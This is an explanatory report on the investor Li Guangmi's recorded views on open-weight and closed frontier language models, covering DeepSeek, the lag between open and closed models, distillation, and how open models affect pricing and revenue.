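# Li Guangmi on open-source and closed-source frontier models

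## Who Li Guangmi is and what he has said on record

Li Guangmi (李广密) is the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing investment firm that buys stakes in large technology companies and publishes research about them. He also regularly comments on the race between Chinese and American developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One dispute in that race concerns models that anyone can download, including Llama from the American company Meta, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. The leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. If a free model is nearly as good as a paid one, the paid one may become hard to sell.

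In January 2025, days after DeepSeek startled the industry by releasing its R1 model, Li organised a private discussion of the company. The published summary contains quotable claims about open and closed models but doesn't name who made them. This makes it easy to overstate Li's part in the dispute and hard to tell what he thinks himself.

### Career, firm and investments

The fullest account of Li's career is F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an entry in an online investor directory, dated September 2026. It is signed only by a "research engine", so the details deserve some caution. By this account, Li joined the technology, media and telecoms team at Sequoia China, an investment firm now called HongShan, after graduating in 2015. He founded Shixiang in late 2019. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describe Shixiang as a venture capital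 firm "spun out from Sequoia China". That suggests a closer tie than F4 Fund's account, which reports only that a former employee started his own firm. Neither account details the firm's ownership.

"Venture capital" is a slightly misleading label too. According to F4 Fund, Shixiang buys into companies that are already large, not young start-ups, either in new funding rounds or from existing shareholders. Its money comes from Chinese entrepreneurs and internet companies that want holdings in global technology. F4 Fund says Shixiang manages $1.5 billion and has between 11 and 50 employees.

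Shixiang publishes a lot for a firm of its size. Its research brand, Overseas Unicorns (海外独角兽), has put out nearly 200 long reports and a podcast. In a 2024 study of OpenAI and Anthropic, carried by the Chinese business site Huxiu, Shixiang's team argued that the two companies were moving in different directions. OpenAI was concentrating on lower costs and on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and its small GPT-4o mini cost 150 times less than the first GPT-4. Anthropic was concentrating on reasoning, above all in writing code. The study is credited to the team rather than to Li personally, a distinction that matters for much of what the firm publishes.

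Shixiang has also invested in DeepSeek, one of the developers at the centre of the dispute. F4 Fund reports that Shixiang put 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million) into DeepSeek's first outside funding round in mid-2026, roughly 3% of the 51 billion yuan raised. There is firmer evidence for a second investment. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), published on 20 November, cites company registration records that list a Shixiang vehicle among the investors in the next round. Those investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a shared partnership, and the round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The records as reported give no figure for Shixiang, but it is not among the five largest contributors. The fifth-largest supplied 7.2% of the partnership's money, so Shixiang's holding from this round should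 be no more than about 1.2% of DeepSeek.

Schneider and colleagues noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek had never taken outside money, so Li had no stake in the company when he convened his discussion. The firm he heads has owned part of DeepSeek since the middle of 2026, which matters for how to read his later comments about it.

His other interests are less clear. F4 Fund lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Doubao chatbot, SpaceX and the games company Epic Games among Shixiang's holdings. Shixiang has reportedly invested in more than twenty companies. F4 Fund also reports that Li has publicly sketched a model portfolio of AI companies that refers to Anthropic, but it treats this as commentary and does not list Anthropic as a Shixiang holding.

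### Open-weight and closed models

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses this definition and adds that users can host such a model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own material. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, so the developer sets the price and can withdraw the model at any time.

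Li and most other Chinese speakers call the downloadable models "open source" (开源). The term comes from ordinary software, and the Chinese press tends to keep the software definition. Zhou, in *中国“霸榜”全球开源大模型*, a news article on the rise of Chinese open models, explains 开源 as opening the source code so that users may modify, use and distribute it, and 闭源 (closed source) as keeping the code private so that users can only call its functions through an interface. This definition fits language models loosely. An outsider can read a program's source code to see how it works and build it again. Weights let the outsider run and alter a model, but the developer has usually kept back the training data and training code, which others would need to rebuild the model or check what went into it. Chinese researchers are aware of the problem, and *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on open AI in China,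 notes sharp disagreement over how to define the term. Artificial Analysis also scores models for openness on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than only classing them as open or closed. When Li or the people he convened speak of "open source", the term is safest read as open weights.

### The record by date

Li's remarks and his firm's publications span several years, and some reveal much more about his own opinions than others. The transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) attributes remarks to him by name, unlike the notes translated by Schneider and colleagues. For several other items, this report has only F4 Fund's one-line descriptions.

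| Date | Occasion | Whose words | Bearing on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Study of OpenAI and Anthropic | Shixiang's team | Compares two closed developers |
| 26 January 2025 | Closed-door discussion of DeepSeek | Unnamed participants, with Li as organiser | Four points on open against closed models, many more on DeepSeek |
| June 2025 | Talk at HongShan's AI Day | Li | None mentioned by F4 Fund, which gives the subject as the main line of AI progress and predictions for 2025 |
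| August 2025 | Quarterly observation on diverging model roadmaps | Shixiang | None mentioned by F4 Fund |
| 10 January 2026 | Panel at the AGI-Next summit, Beijing | Li, as moderator | A remark on the growth of Chinese open models, and questions about Qwen |
| First quarter of 2026 | Report, *The New AGI Landscape* | Shixiang | None mentioned by F4 Fund |

The best evidence of Li's own views should be the quarterly series (全球大模型季报) on Zhang Xiaojun's business interview podcast (张小珺商业访谈录), where he talks about large models at length and under his own name. The series is missing from the table, and no dated statement on open models from it has turned up to compare with the notes and the panel. Li may well have told Zhang what he thinks of Llama, so this gap in the evidence doesn't show that he kept quiet on the subject.

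### The January 2025 notes

At the discussion of 26 January 2025, dozens of AI researchers, investors and people building AI products talked about DeepSeek's techniques, its organisational culture and the likely effects of its sudden fame. The summary has more than eighty numbered points, most of them a few sentences long, grouped under headings that often include a striking line from the discussion. No point is attributed to a named speaker, and Li is mentioned only in the introduction, as the organiser.

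*A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025) translates the technical points that ChinaTalk had put behind a paywall, and several of them are still in the first person. One speaker is "not sure" how efficiently R1 learned from its training examples and guesses at what OpenAI had done. Another has heard that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, labelled training data himself. The notes therefore mix technical judgement with guesswork and hearsay, and readers cannot tell whether a point came from an engineer who had trained such models or an investor who had read about them.

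The speakers' names are missing, so it is unclear which points are Li's. One point begins with what "we" look for when investing, but Li was not the only investor in the room. The same point praises the business models of both DeepSeek and ByteDance. If Li said that, it would matter whether Shixiang already owned ByteDance shares, but F4 Fund gives no date for the holding. The praise is also hard to reconcile with two earlier points, that money is not a high priority for DeepSeek and that AI does not yet have a good business model, so more than one person was evidently talking.

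The points on open and closed models differ in the same way. One is that the two kinds of model do not conflict: cloud companies such as Amazon offer both, their plans have not changed, and the two will continue to coexist. The next is that open models control profit margins across the whole market, and that closed developers will be in serious difficulty if the gap in ability becomes small. Elsewhere in the notes, a participant argued that open models that reproduce closed ones at lower cost also benefit the closed ones.

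These positions may be compatible, because a cloud company earns money whichever model its customers run, while a company that depends on selling access to its own model does not. But nobody in the notes makes that argument, so it should not be attributed to Li. The heading over this group of points comes from the more pessimistic position, that closed source "will struggle" if capabilities are similar. The notes don't show that Li holds that view or that he expects open and closed source to coexist peacefully. Nor should he be credited with the notes' estimates of a Chinese lag of three to nine months and a tenfold saving in computing power for developers that follow others, which came from unnamed participants at his event.

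Translation adds a smaller uncertainty. ChinaTalk translated the technical points by machine, and its version sometimes differs from Cosmia Nebula's. In both, a participant argues that the most important thing about DeepSeek was that R1 could do without supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage of training on worked examples, rather than its openness or low cost. ChinaTalk's version limits this to "inference tasks" and Cosmia Nebula's to "logical tasks". The Chinese word was probably 推理, which can mean either reasoning or running a finished model, and only reasoning makes sense here. Cosmia Nebula admits to being unable to work out another sentence. This does little to change the general argument about open models, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any single point.

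### The AGI-Next panel

A year later Li spoke in public at the AGI-Next summit, mostly asking questions as a panel moderator. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing developer that had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, hosted the summit on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The panelists were Tang Jie of Zhipu; Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Qwen; Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent; and the computer scientist Yang Qiang.

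Li's clearest attributable statement on open models is in his opening question to Yao. In Geopolitechs' translation, he said that 2025 had seen "explosive growth in China's open-source models" and in coding, while Silicon Valley companies had begun to specialise. He then asked Yao about this divergence.

Li's observation about the growth of open models holds up well. After DeepSeek's breakthrough pushed more Chinese companies towards open releases, Zhou reported that nine of the ten leading open models on a ranking by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were Chinese. But Li was describing the number and popularity of open models, not how far they trail the best closed ones. Tang gave the panel's bluntest judgement on this, saying that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed.

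As a moderator, Li asked which company in the world was most likely to lead the next big change of method, and whether software agents could soon handle a week or two of human work. These questions suggest that he is more interested in who finds the next method than in who copies the last one, though moderators also ask what the audience wants to hear.

### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

Qwen is the only one of the three open model families that Li is known to have discussed in his own name. At AGI-Next he asked Lin about Qwen's future "ecological niche", given Alibaba's strength in selling to businesses, and later about its work on agents. Neither question was about Qwen's openness, and Lin began his answer to the first by saying that he could not comment directly on company strategy. Qwen does not appear in the January 2025 notes.

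Li convened a discussion devoted to DeepSeek, and his firm later bought shares in the company, so he clearly takes it seriously. But the detailed opinions about DeepSeek that circulate alongside his name are those of his unnamed guests, and no assessment of its models in his own words has turned up. The investment is weak evidence that he thinks open models in general will overtake closed ones, since a shareholder can expect DeepSeek to do well without believing that.

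There is no known statement by Li about Llama. The model does not appear in the notes, although one participant had heard that Meta, its developer, was still trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results.

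## The gap between open and closed models, and whether it can close

Li has not put a number on the gap between open and closed models in any known statement. The eighth instalment of the quarterly series, *127. 大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), came out on 24 December. According to its published summary, the episode was about a contest between two alliances, one around OpenAI and one around Google, and about online learning, a possible new training method in which a model keeps learning from its users. The summary doesn't mention open-weight models. The arguments about catching up therefore come from the January 2025 notes, which don't name the speakers.

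### Three to nine months between countries

The best-known figure in those notes compares Chinese and American AI, not open and closed models. A participant said that outsiders used to think Chinese AI was two years behind American AI, and that DeepSeek had shown the real gap to be three to nine months. In the English version by Schneider and colleagues, the gap is "even shorter" in some areas. The Chinese text, which Cosmia Nebula reproduced below the translation, has 甚至某些方面更强, "even stronger in some respects", which means that China is already ahead in some areas, not just closer behind.

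Both versions compare two countries, and in January 2025 each country had both open and closed models. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, while Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max only through its own service. On an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, Qwen2.5-Max scored 132.5 and DeepSeek's open V3 model scored 132.3. China's open and closed models were then about equal, and both trailed OpenAI's o1, which scored 140.6.

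The two gaps have become easier to confuse since then. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discuss now all come from Chinese companies, whereas they used to be almost always Llamas. Comparing the best open model with the best closed one now usually also means comparing a Chinese model with an American one. The two comparisons would differ again if a Chinese developer kept its best model closed. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, was more favourable to China, writing in an issue brief that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead". But it compared them with their "global counterparts", and on adoption as well as ability, so this isn't evidence that open models have caught up with the best closed ones.

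### Why a follower can move fast

The notes divide developers into explorers (探索者), who search for the next method, and followers (追赶者), who reproduce a method that already works. One participant compared AI progress to a step function, which stays flat and then jumps. An explorer has to train many models to find the next jump, and outsiders don't see most of that spending. A follower starts after the jump, knows which idea worked, and needs about a tenth of the computing power.

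The notes give no source for the participant's figure of a tenth, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many and the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about eight times as many, yet V3 scored higher than either. So the figure is plausible. However, the estimates leave out failed experiments, which probably account for most of the extra compute an explorer needs. They also don't show how much of DeepSeek's saving came from following and how much from good engineering.

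A follower also knows what the finished product looks like. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the method, but anyone could see that a model trained to work through intermediate steps did better on hard problems. A participant pointed out that a follower could look for characteristic words in those steps and aim for the final form from the start. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview.

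By the account in the notes, DeepSeek built R1 roughly as follows:

1. It began with V3-Base, a general language model. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The model's written reasoning grew longer and longer, although nobody had shown it worked examples.
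2. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first supplied some worked examples, so that the model would explore from a better starting point, and then used the same kind of trial and error.
3. The resulting internal model wrote about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds and trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on the whole set.
4. A last round of training on human preferences adjusted how the model answers people.

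One participant concluded that the first step works only if the base model is clever enough. Suppose the base model solves a problem one time in ten. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so training usually has something to reinforce. If the model solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance falls to 1.6%. The recipe was cheap for a company that already had V3, but it would have been little use with a weak base model.

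The third argument for fast catching up was about reasoning models. A participant said that their architecture had stayed much the same, so a follower needed better data and training but no new design. Starting from nothing would be harder in long text (长文本) or multimodality (handling images and sound). The English translation has "LLMs" instead of "long text", which makes little sense because R1 is itself a large language model.

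Another participant thought R1 had been easy for others to follow because it was a small advance. They compared it with "Consensus 32", in which a model answers a question 32 times and the most common answer wins. In this participant's view, R1 used a similar amount of computation on one long chain of thought and was no more efficient. They also thought it had turned parallel attempts into a sequence (the English translation garbles this) and made existing abilities easier to reach without extending them.

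### Why following may not lead to overtaking

The same notes contain an argument that followers will never take the lead, because the tenfold saving applies only to steps that somebody else has already taken. One participant said that a follower avoids the cost of exploring but will always be following. Another said that China was still reproducing other people's technical solutions. OpenAI had proposed reasoning, and the next difference between the labs would be who could propose "the next reasoning".

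I don't think this can be a law, and the notes supply a partial counterexample in R1-Zero.

DeepSeek was following OpenAI when it set out to build a reasoning model, but participants saw its discovery that it could leave out the worked examples as new. A follower can also use the resources it saves by following to explore.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, has a more definite limit. The teacher model answers a large number of prompts, and training makes the student more likely to give the same answers, whether or not they are right. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, and nothing in the procedure trains it to do better than the teacher. One participant said flatly that nobody could surpass OpenAI this way.

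Participants also worried that distillation makes a model's answers less diverse. This matters because in the first step of R1's training, the model learns by trial and error from the differences between its attempts. If all 16 attempts follow the teacher's usual approach and fail, the model learns nothing from them. A distilled model can therefore start out strong but have less room to improve. Another participant doubted that general ability could be distilled at all, since most tasks outside mathematics and code have no automatic check and the teacher's special chains of thought are hard to obtain. Another practical worry was that a company that uses distillation to avoid solving the hardest training problems may be stuck when the next generation of methods arrives.

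R1 shows that these limits apply only to copying without further training. Its third step was distillation from DeepSeek's own internal model, and one participant thought nothing was lost in it. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, which another participant said improved a great deal with further trial and error. A developer that copies first and then trains against its own checkable rewards can in principle surpass the teacher, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether it matches the teacher's.

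The last argument is that closed developers can use everything open developers publish. The English translation reverses this, saying that open models can do everything closed models do. The Chinese says that closed models can reproduce everything in open ones at lower cost, which is good news for closed developers. Once DeepSeek had described R1's training, a closed developer could try the same method on a stronger base model with more chips, while DeepSeek couldn't read its rivals' unpublished methods. An open developer can still catch up with an earlier closed model, but it is hard to build a lasting lead on published techniques.

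### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the months between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60.

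*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August 2026 study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model in each of three eras. The researchers divided the history of language models into eras because a benchmark that separates models well in one year is too easy a few years later. For each era they chose leading open and closed models and tests from the time: school mathematics and short programs for the first era; competition mathematics and expert questions for the second, focused on reasoning; and long coding and research tasks for the third, focused on agents, which are models that carry out work in many steps. They ran most of the tests themselves, set the best result in each era to 100 and averaged the scores.

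The table gives their matches. The study's text has no figure in months for the first era, so the table's figure uses Epoch AI's release dates. The last column divides each lag by the average time between leading closed releases in that era, which was 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Lag in months | Lag in closed releases |
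|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 20 | 2.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.6 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. That is about right in months, and it is good evidence for the first case in the notes. It also counts against the idea that reasoning was unusually easy to catch up on, since open developers caught up faster on agents, an area where participants in January 2025 thought DeepSeek had hardly begun. But the last column shows no such progress, because closed developers also became faster and an open model still arrived two to four closed releases late. Even a lag that keeps halving never reaches zero, and three eras are very few points for a trend.

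How close R1 came to OpenAI's models depends on which one it is compared with. The January 2025 version was 12.1 points short of o1-preview on the SemiAnalysis tests, and DeepSeek needed the update of 28 May to close the gap. On Epoch AI's index, that update scored 139.6, within a point of the full o1 from the previous December. But OpenAI had released o3 six weeks before the update, and o3 scored 144.2, which was 4.6 points higher.

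Benchmarks may also make trailing models look better than they are. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic's products are better and partly because developers can easily train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping, but they think the open models of summer 2026 can do such work.

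### A steady lag and a growing difference

Measurements of the current frontier show less movement than the comparison by era. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. For the period since January 2026, it reported four months and 8 points. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tested DeepSeek's V4 model in spring 2026, found open models falling further behind the American frontier. The Center's chart compares the best publicly released American and Chinese models in five domains, so strictly it measures the gap between countries.

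Closed models' lead in ability can grow even while open models' lag in months stays steady or shrinks. If the lag is fixed, the difference in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which closed models improve. In an invented example, closed models start at 100 points and gain one point a month in the first year and two a month in the second, while open models are always exactly four months behind. The gap is four points at the end of the first year and eight at the end of the second.

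| Date | Closed models | Open models | Lag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first year | 112 | 108 | 4 months | 4 points |
| End of second year | 136 | 128 | 4 months | 8 points |

The open developers are still the same number of months behind, but the gap in points has doubled. The lag in months is more useful for judging when a given ability will become freely available, and the gap in points for choosing a model or comparing two countries' strength today. Epoch AI's own figures don't show this kind of acceleration. They imply that closed models gained a little over two points a month in the first case and two in the second, so the slightly larger gap in the second case comes from a longer lag. Both are rounded averages, and the change is too small to support a firm conclusion.

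An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up in every area, and rejects the popular view that all models will level off and become alike. Its prediction seems more likely to be right. The notes' argument that some abilities are easier to reproduce than others also suggests this.

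### Models that nobody outside can test

All these figures use release dates, and a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. A participant in January 2025 said that none of the leading models was public at the time. In the Chinese, the participant suggests that DeepSeek's success might lead OpenAI and others to hide their good models, then adds that these companies might no longer be able to hide them.

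The lag between finished models is the public lag plus the closed developer's delay before release, minus the open developer's delay. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. They mention these delays to show that holding models back isn't new and so can't explain why the lag has shrunk. That argument is fair for the trend, but a delay matters more when the public lag is shorter. Adding 114 days to a lag of 4.8 months gives about eight and a half months, if the open developer releases its model as soon as it is finished.

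Open developers don't always release a model's weights at launch. Willison (2026) noted that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, customers could use it only through the company's service, and Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. Until the weights were out, it was a closed model by the usual definition. Moonshot's own benchmarks put it roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but how far it lagged behind them depends on whether the lag is measured to the launch or to the release of the weights.

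Keeping a model private can also lengthen the lag itself. R1's developers had o1-preview as a target, and distillation requires a teacher model whose answers the follower can collect. A model used only inside the company that made it provides neither a target nor answers, so followers may not start catching up to it until it is released.

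## What a nearly equal open model does to closed developers

If open models stay a few months behind, closed developers have only a few months to charge for being better. One participant in the January 2025 notes made the stronger claim that open models control the whole market's profit margins. In the translation by Schneider and colleagues, the participant reasoned that if an open model can do 95% of what a closed one does, and the closed one is too expensive, buyers can use the open one for everything.

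### The argument, with a missing step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An open model does 95% of what the best closed model does.
2. The closed model costs a lot more.
3. Buyers can switch, and will do so if the extra ability isn't worth the extra money.
4. Closed developers therefore can't charge much more than the open price, even to customers who never switch.

The participant didn't explain why the open model would be cheap. The likely reason is that many companies can sell access to the same model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of running it. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training. A closed developer has to pay for training out of the margin between its price and its running costs, and a cheap open model reduces that margin.

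The 95% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the open model does 95 out of 100 jobs as well as the closed model. A buyer would then use the open model for those 95 and pay the closed developer, perhaps a great deal, for the other five. Or it could mean that the open model succeeds 95% as often at each job, so that it succeeds about 94 times where the closed model succeeds 99 times.

Li has made no known statement under his own name about closed developers' profits. The closest he comes is a reference to Anthropic in his model portfolio, which hints that he sees a future for at least one closed developer. Another participant at his event said that American AI labs did not have a good business model either.

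### When five percentage points are worth paying for

Take the second meaning. A buyer should pay for the closed model only up to this price:

highest price = open model's price + (closed success rate − open success rate) × value of the task

Suppose a finished task is worth $100 and the open model costs $1 per attempt. If the task has one step, the closed model succeeds 99% of the time and the open model 94%. The five-point difference is worth $5, so the buyer should pay at most $6 per attempt for the closed model. If the task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the closed model succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and the open model 29% (0.94²⁰), so the closed model is worth up to $54. The table changes only the number of steps.

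| Steps | Closed model succeeds | Open model succeeds | Highest price for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% | $6 |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | $23 |
| 20 | 82% | 29% | $54 |
| 35 | 70% | 11% | $60 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.2% | $37 |

The advantage peaks at about 35 steps. Beyond that the closed model fails too often as well.

The formula assumes that the buyer knows both success rates, cares only about the average result and can switch for free. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing but does no damage. If failure does cause damage, the cost of that damage is added to the value of the task. The longer examples further assume that steps fail independently and that the model never corrects a mistake, which makes them harsher than most real work.

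But the assumption that matters most is that the buyer gets only one attempt. Suppose the buyer can check the 20-step result for free, as with a program that has good automatic tests, and keeps trying until it passes. The open model needs about three and a half attempts, or $3.45 per finished task. The closed model is then worth at most $2.82 per attempt, down from $54. If checking each attempt takes $10 worth of somebody's time, the limit rises to about $21.

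So a nearly equal open model should hurt closed developers most in short tasks and in long tasks that are easy to check. Closed developers can still charge a lot for long tasks whose mistakes are hard to spot. The same formula applies between two closed developers. If OpenAI's model is almost as good as Anthropic's, OpenAI's price limits what Anthropic can charge, whatever the open models cost.

### Whether developers have switched

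Participants in January 2025 did not think the switch had begun. One said there had been no large-scale migration to DeepSeek because the leading models were better at following instructions in coding, but was unsure how long that would last. Another pointed out that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet specifically to use tools, which made it well suited to building agents. That fits the worked example of a 20-step task. A participant thought even DeepSeek's older V2 model was already good enough for most users. Cloud companies continued to sell both open and closed models.

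Much of the advantage in tool use has since disappeared. Chen (2026) writes in *大模型产业的开源与闭源之争*, an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the open models released around July 2026 each matched Claude Opus 4.7 on coding and agent tasks. Cloutier and colleagues make the slightly more cautious claim that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do "many of the same" tasks that made Anthropic's revenue take off. Neither source compares the open models with Fable 5, the stronger model that Anthropic had released by then.

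Usage has shifted toward open models too, at least on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that model developers charge for. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reported in December 2025 that closed models still had about 70%, citing a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *国产大模型开源提速生态卡位战进入落地周期* (Yuan Chuanxi, 2026) gives open models 34% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 65% in June. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) gives them 69.1% in one week around the start of June, counting only tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named model.

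Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter in July, up from less than 10% in early 2025, according to *硅谷推翻“闭源安全叙事”，2.8万亿参数中国大模型重构AI开放秩序* (吕, 2026).

OpenRouter, however, is a poor sample of the whole market. As 吕 notes, it mainly reflects independent developers, smaller companies and agent systems, while most traffic to the big developers' models goes through their own platforms or dedicated clouds. Its users are also the most likely to switch models, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Still, open models appear to be heavily used elsewhere too. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid developer service at the end of March.

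Token counts also give cheap and expensive tokens the same weight. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a research paper that found closed models cost users six times as much as open ones on average. If open models have 65% of the tokens and closed tokens cost six times as much, buyers spend $65 on open models for every $210 on closed ones, and closed developers still get about 76% of the money. This rough illustration combines figures from two sources, but it shows how closed developers can keep most of the sales even after losing most of the usage.

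The same paper casts some doubt on the third premise. Open models had about 90% of closed models' performance at release and soon caught up, yet closed models kept about 80% of usage, though that share probably predates the shift on OpenRouter. The researchers estimated that buyers could save about $25 billion a year by switching where it made sense. Buyers may have been slow or badly informed, or many may have found the last 10% worth six times the price. The 20-step example makes the second explanation quite believable.

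### Prices are moving from both sides

Some open models are extremely cheap. Yuan Chuanxi lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash at 1 yuan (about $0.15) per million tokens and Tencent's larger Hy4 at 6 yuan (about $0.90) per million input tokens. In July 2026, Tunguz compared prices for a mix of nine input tokens to each output token. He found that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but that the median leading open model cost only about 15% less. A buyer who needs one of the stronger open models may therefore save much less than the usual "one tenth of the price" claim implies.

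Closed developers have been releasing cheaper models. On 24 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Anthropic released Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 in ability, at half the price. On 23 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper models from the same family as its flagship, and Anthropic released a new model at almost the same time, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀*.

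The argument in the notes predicts this, but open models needn't be the cause. Two closed developers cutting prices on the same day could just be competing with each other. Running a model has also become cheaper. Tunguz reports that OpenAI cut this cost by 50%, and a price cut that only passes on lower costs doesn't reduce the margin.

DeepSeek raised its prices in late summer and its revenue went up. That is hard to explain if competing hosts always force an open model's price down to the cost of running it.

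Rolfes (2026) argues in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for investors, that a model with the most expensive tokens can still be the cheapest per job. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and finishes a job in 100,000 tokens, while another charges $2 and needs 800,000. The job costs $1 with the first model and $1.60 with the second. So the second premise, that the closed model costs more, can be false even when its list price is five times higher.

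### Closed developers' revenue

Closed developers are not struggling to sell. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reports the following revenue for 2026:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | |
| Second | $11.555 billion | 144% |
| Third | $16.956 billion | 47% |

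The slowdown in the third quarter coincided with July's strong open releases and with Anthropic's own cheaper models. But one quarter is weak evidence, and revenue that grows 47% a quarter still more than quadruples in a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $40 billion in August, against $65 billion for Anthropic in July. Both figures come from a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) summarised in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Evans (2026) warns that they aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts sales before paying the partners that run its models and OpenAI counts them afterwards. The Financial Times headline supports the notes' argument better than the revenue figures do, since it suggests that many customers will settle for less than the best model, though they may be choosing a cheaper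 closed model rather than an open one.

These revenue figures are not a good test of a claim about margins, because a company can sell far more while earning less on each sale. Anthropic could have grown this much even if open models held its prices down. The figures do contradict the notes' heading that closed source "will struggle" if capabilities are similar, unless the models were never similar enough on the work that customers pay most for. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot and gives away its models, offered a reason to think they weren't. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he said that intelligence isn't interchangeable like electricity, because different models' tokens are not the same.

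### How an open developer earns money

Companies that give models away have a harder time making money. Sacra estimates DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million. Anthropic took in about 230 times as much in the first six months. DeepSeek's revenue then grew quickly, reaching an annualised $1 billion in September by Sacra's estimate.

The best account of where this money comes from is the leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. The minutes call for some caution because one circulating text carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that business customers were the largest source of revenue. DeepSeek's licence lets companies run its models on their own machines without paying, so ChinaTalk infers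 that these customers are buying tokens from DeepSeek's own service. Liang apparently gave a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from them this year, and thought that enough growth could bring a net profit and a successful stock market listing. His figure is plausible, since Sacra's estimates would imply about $450 million from all customers if September's pace held to December.

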